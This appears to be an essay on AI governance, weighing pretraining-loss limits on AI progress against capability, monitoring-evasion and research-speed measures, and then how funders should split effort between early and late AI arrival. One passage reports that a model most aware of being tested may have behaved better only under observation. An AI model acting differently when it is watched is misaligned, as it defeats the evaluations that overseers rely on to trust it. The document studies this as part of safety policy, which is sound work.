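In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed using pretraining loss in this way. AI companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, also want such limits, with safeguards in place before each step up.

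Pretraining loss is useful for this purpose because it summarises broad ability in one number and saturates more slowly than benchmarks. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so it can give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for yet.

It is also a better guide than the amount of computation used in training. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use that measure, applying to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. But most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Better algorithms had made up the difference. Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold ten times lower. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had warned that laws built around the scale of pretraining would fit badly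 once companies found other ways to improve their models.

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki. Kaplan also wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit.

The loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The reasoning model o3 had a worse loss, 0.902, but scored 149. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three successive Sonnet models from Anthropic also had the same loss, 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

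Companies could also make the loss look worse at almost no cost. A measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it (Goodhart's law). Changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, or adding a second training objective, could raise the loss without weakening the finished model, and customers wouldn't notice because they don't pay for a low loss. To lower a capability score, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it, and auditors could detect that lie more easily.

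Kaplan's last objection is that if a limit kept companies from improving pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan thinks is more dangerous. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. In an automated audit of four models from the same generation, misaligned behaviour fell as the pretrained model got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

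This evidence is thin. Kaplan calls it preliminary and notes that Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, so it may simply have behaved better under observation. There is also a counterargument, because OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve too. The objection about reinforcement learning gains is much better supported than the one about safety because it rests on scores from both companies.

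Companies that share a limit would also have to use the same test. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different texts, and Mowshowitz points out that differences in training affect the results too. The companies would need either a shared test set, kept out of their training data, or a separate limit for each company.

Kaplan would keep using loss as an early warning and add capability scores measured after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes related figures, including AI's share of research work and how well people oversee its actions. Outside evaluators with employee-level access would test the strongest models before release.

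Using several measures makes a dangerous model harder to miss but also causes more false alarms. If two independent measures each catch 80% of crossings and give a false alarm 10% of the time, pausing when either one signals a crossing catches 96% of crossings and gives a false alarm 19% of the time. A company can use the capacity rule to decide whether the extra false alarms are worth accepting. If missing a crossing is nine times as bad as an unnecessary pause, the company should pause whenever the chance of a crossing is above 10%.

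Limiting one kind of progress can also cause a jump later. Lorica notes that companies could use the pause to find better training methods. When the limit is lifted, they would apply all of them at once, much as gw thinks OpenAI did in early 2026. A monitoring milestone would therefore have to cover the model that comes after the pause, which may be much stronger than the one whose loss reached the limit.

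Delays measured in days or weeks have a related weakness, because the amount of growth they cover depends on how fast the trend moves. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for laws that would pace AI development and prevent full recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. At METR's latest pace, six weeks is about 0.4 doublings. If the doubling time halved, the same growth would take only three weeks. A condition such as Pachocki's milestone holds however fast the trend moves, if someone can check whether the company has met it.

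### Weighting early and late timings

Governments, charities and researchers preparing for very capable AI have to divide their effort between an early arrival and a late one. Some people would give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify, because there is less time to prepare, fewer people are working on it, and those active now will have more influence. If AI arrives late, others will have many years to correct today's mistakes.

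The argument for giving more weight to late arrival is that many valuable investments are slow. Training researchers, building institutions and passing laws can take a decade, so they contribute little if the threshold comes in two years. Extra effort may also achieve less when there is little time to use it. But work done now for the late 2030s may be obsolete by then. How good the future would be if the effort succeeded also matters, and this could differ between early and late arrival. The size of each consideration depends on the kind of work, so none of them settles the weighting.

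In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) argues against choosing between "short" and "long" timelines, because nobody has enough evidence to identify the date. Even people known for expecting AI soon give substantial probability to much later dates. Ord recommends protecting against an early arrival now while preparing for a late one in a world that may have changed a great deal. Ord's median for transformative AI, meaning AI able to take over the world or at least double the pace of science, is 2038, but in an August 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord could not rule out its arrival within nine months.

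Ord's argument applies more strongly to groups than to individuals. One person may do best by preparing for whichever timing suits their skills, but if everyone in a field prepares for the same timing, the field risks being unprepared for any other.

To see how much the weighting matters, suppose a foundation divides a budget between early and late arrival, and each doubling of the money for one of them adds the same benefit if that arrival happens. The best share for early arrival is then its probability times its weight, divided by the sum of that product and the same product for late arrival. The table uses 20% and 50%, close to Erdil's and Kokotajlo's probabilities for an intelligence explosion before 2029.

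| Chance of early arrival | Early work counts double | Equal weights | Late work counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% | 33% |

Across the six cases, the best share to spend on early arrival ranges from 11% to 67%. A foundation that spends 67% when 11% would have been right gets only the benefit it could have had from about half the budget, well divided. If it spends 40%, it loses the equivalent of at most 19% of the budget in any of the cases. A middle share is therefore a good choice when the foundation's advisers disagree. This depends on diminishing returns, because if every dollar did equal good, the best plan would put everything on one side.

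The foundation can also spend the two shares at different times. Money for an early arrival is useful only if the foundation spends it soon. Of the 60% for a late arrival, only the money for slow projects, such as training researchers, is needed now. The foundation can keep the rest in reserve and move it to urgent work if the horizon passes 400 hours by September 2027, which is the signpost for AI speeding up research.
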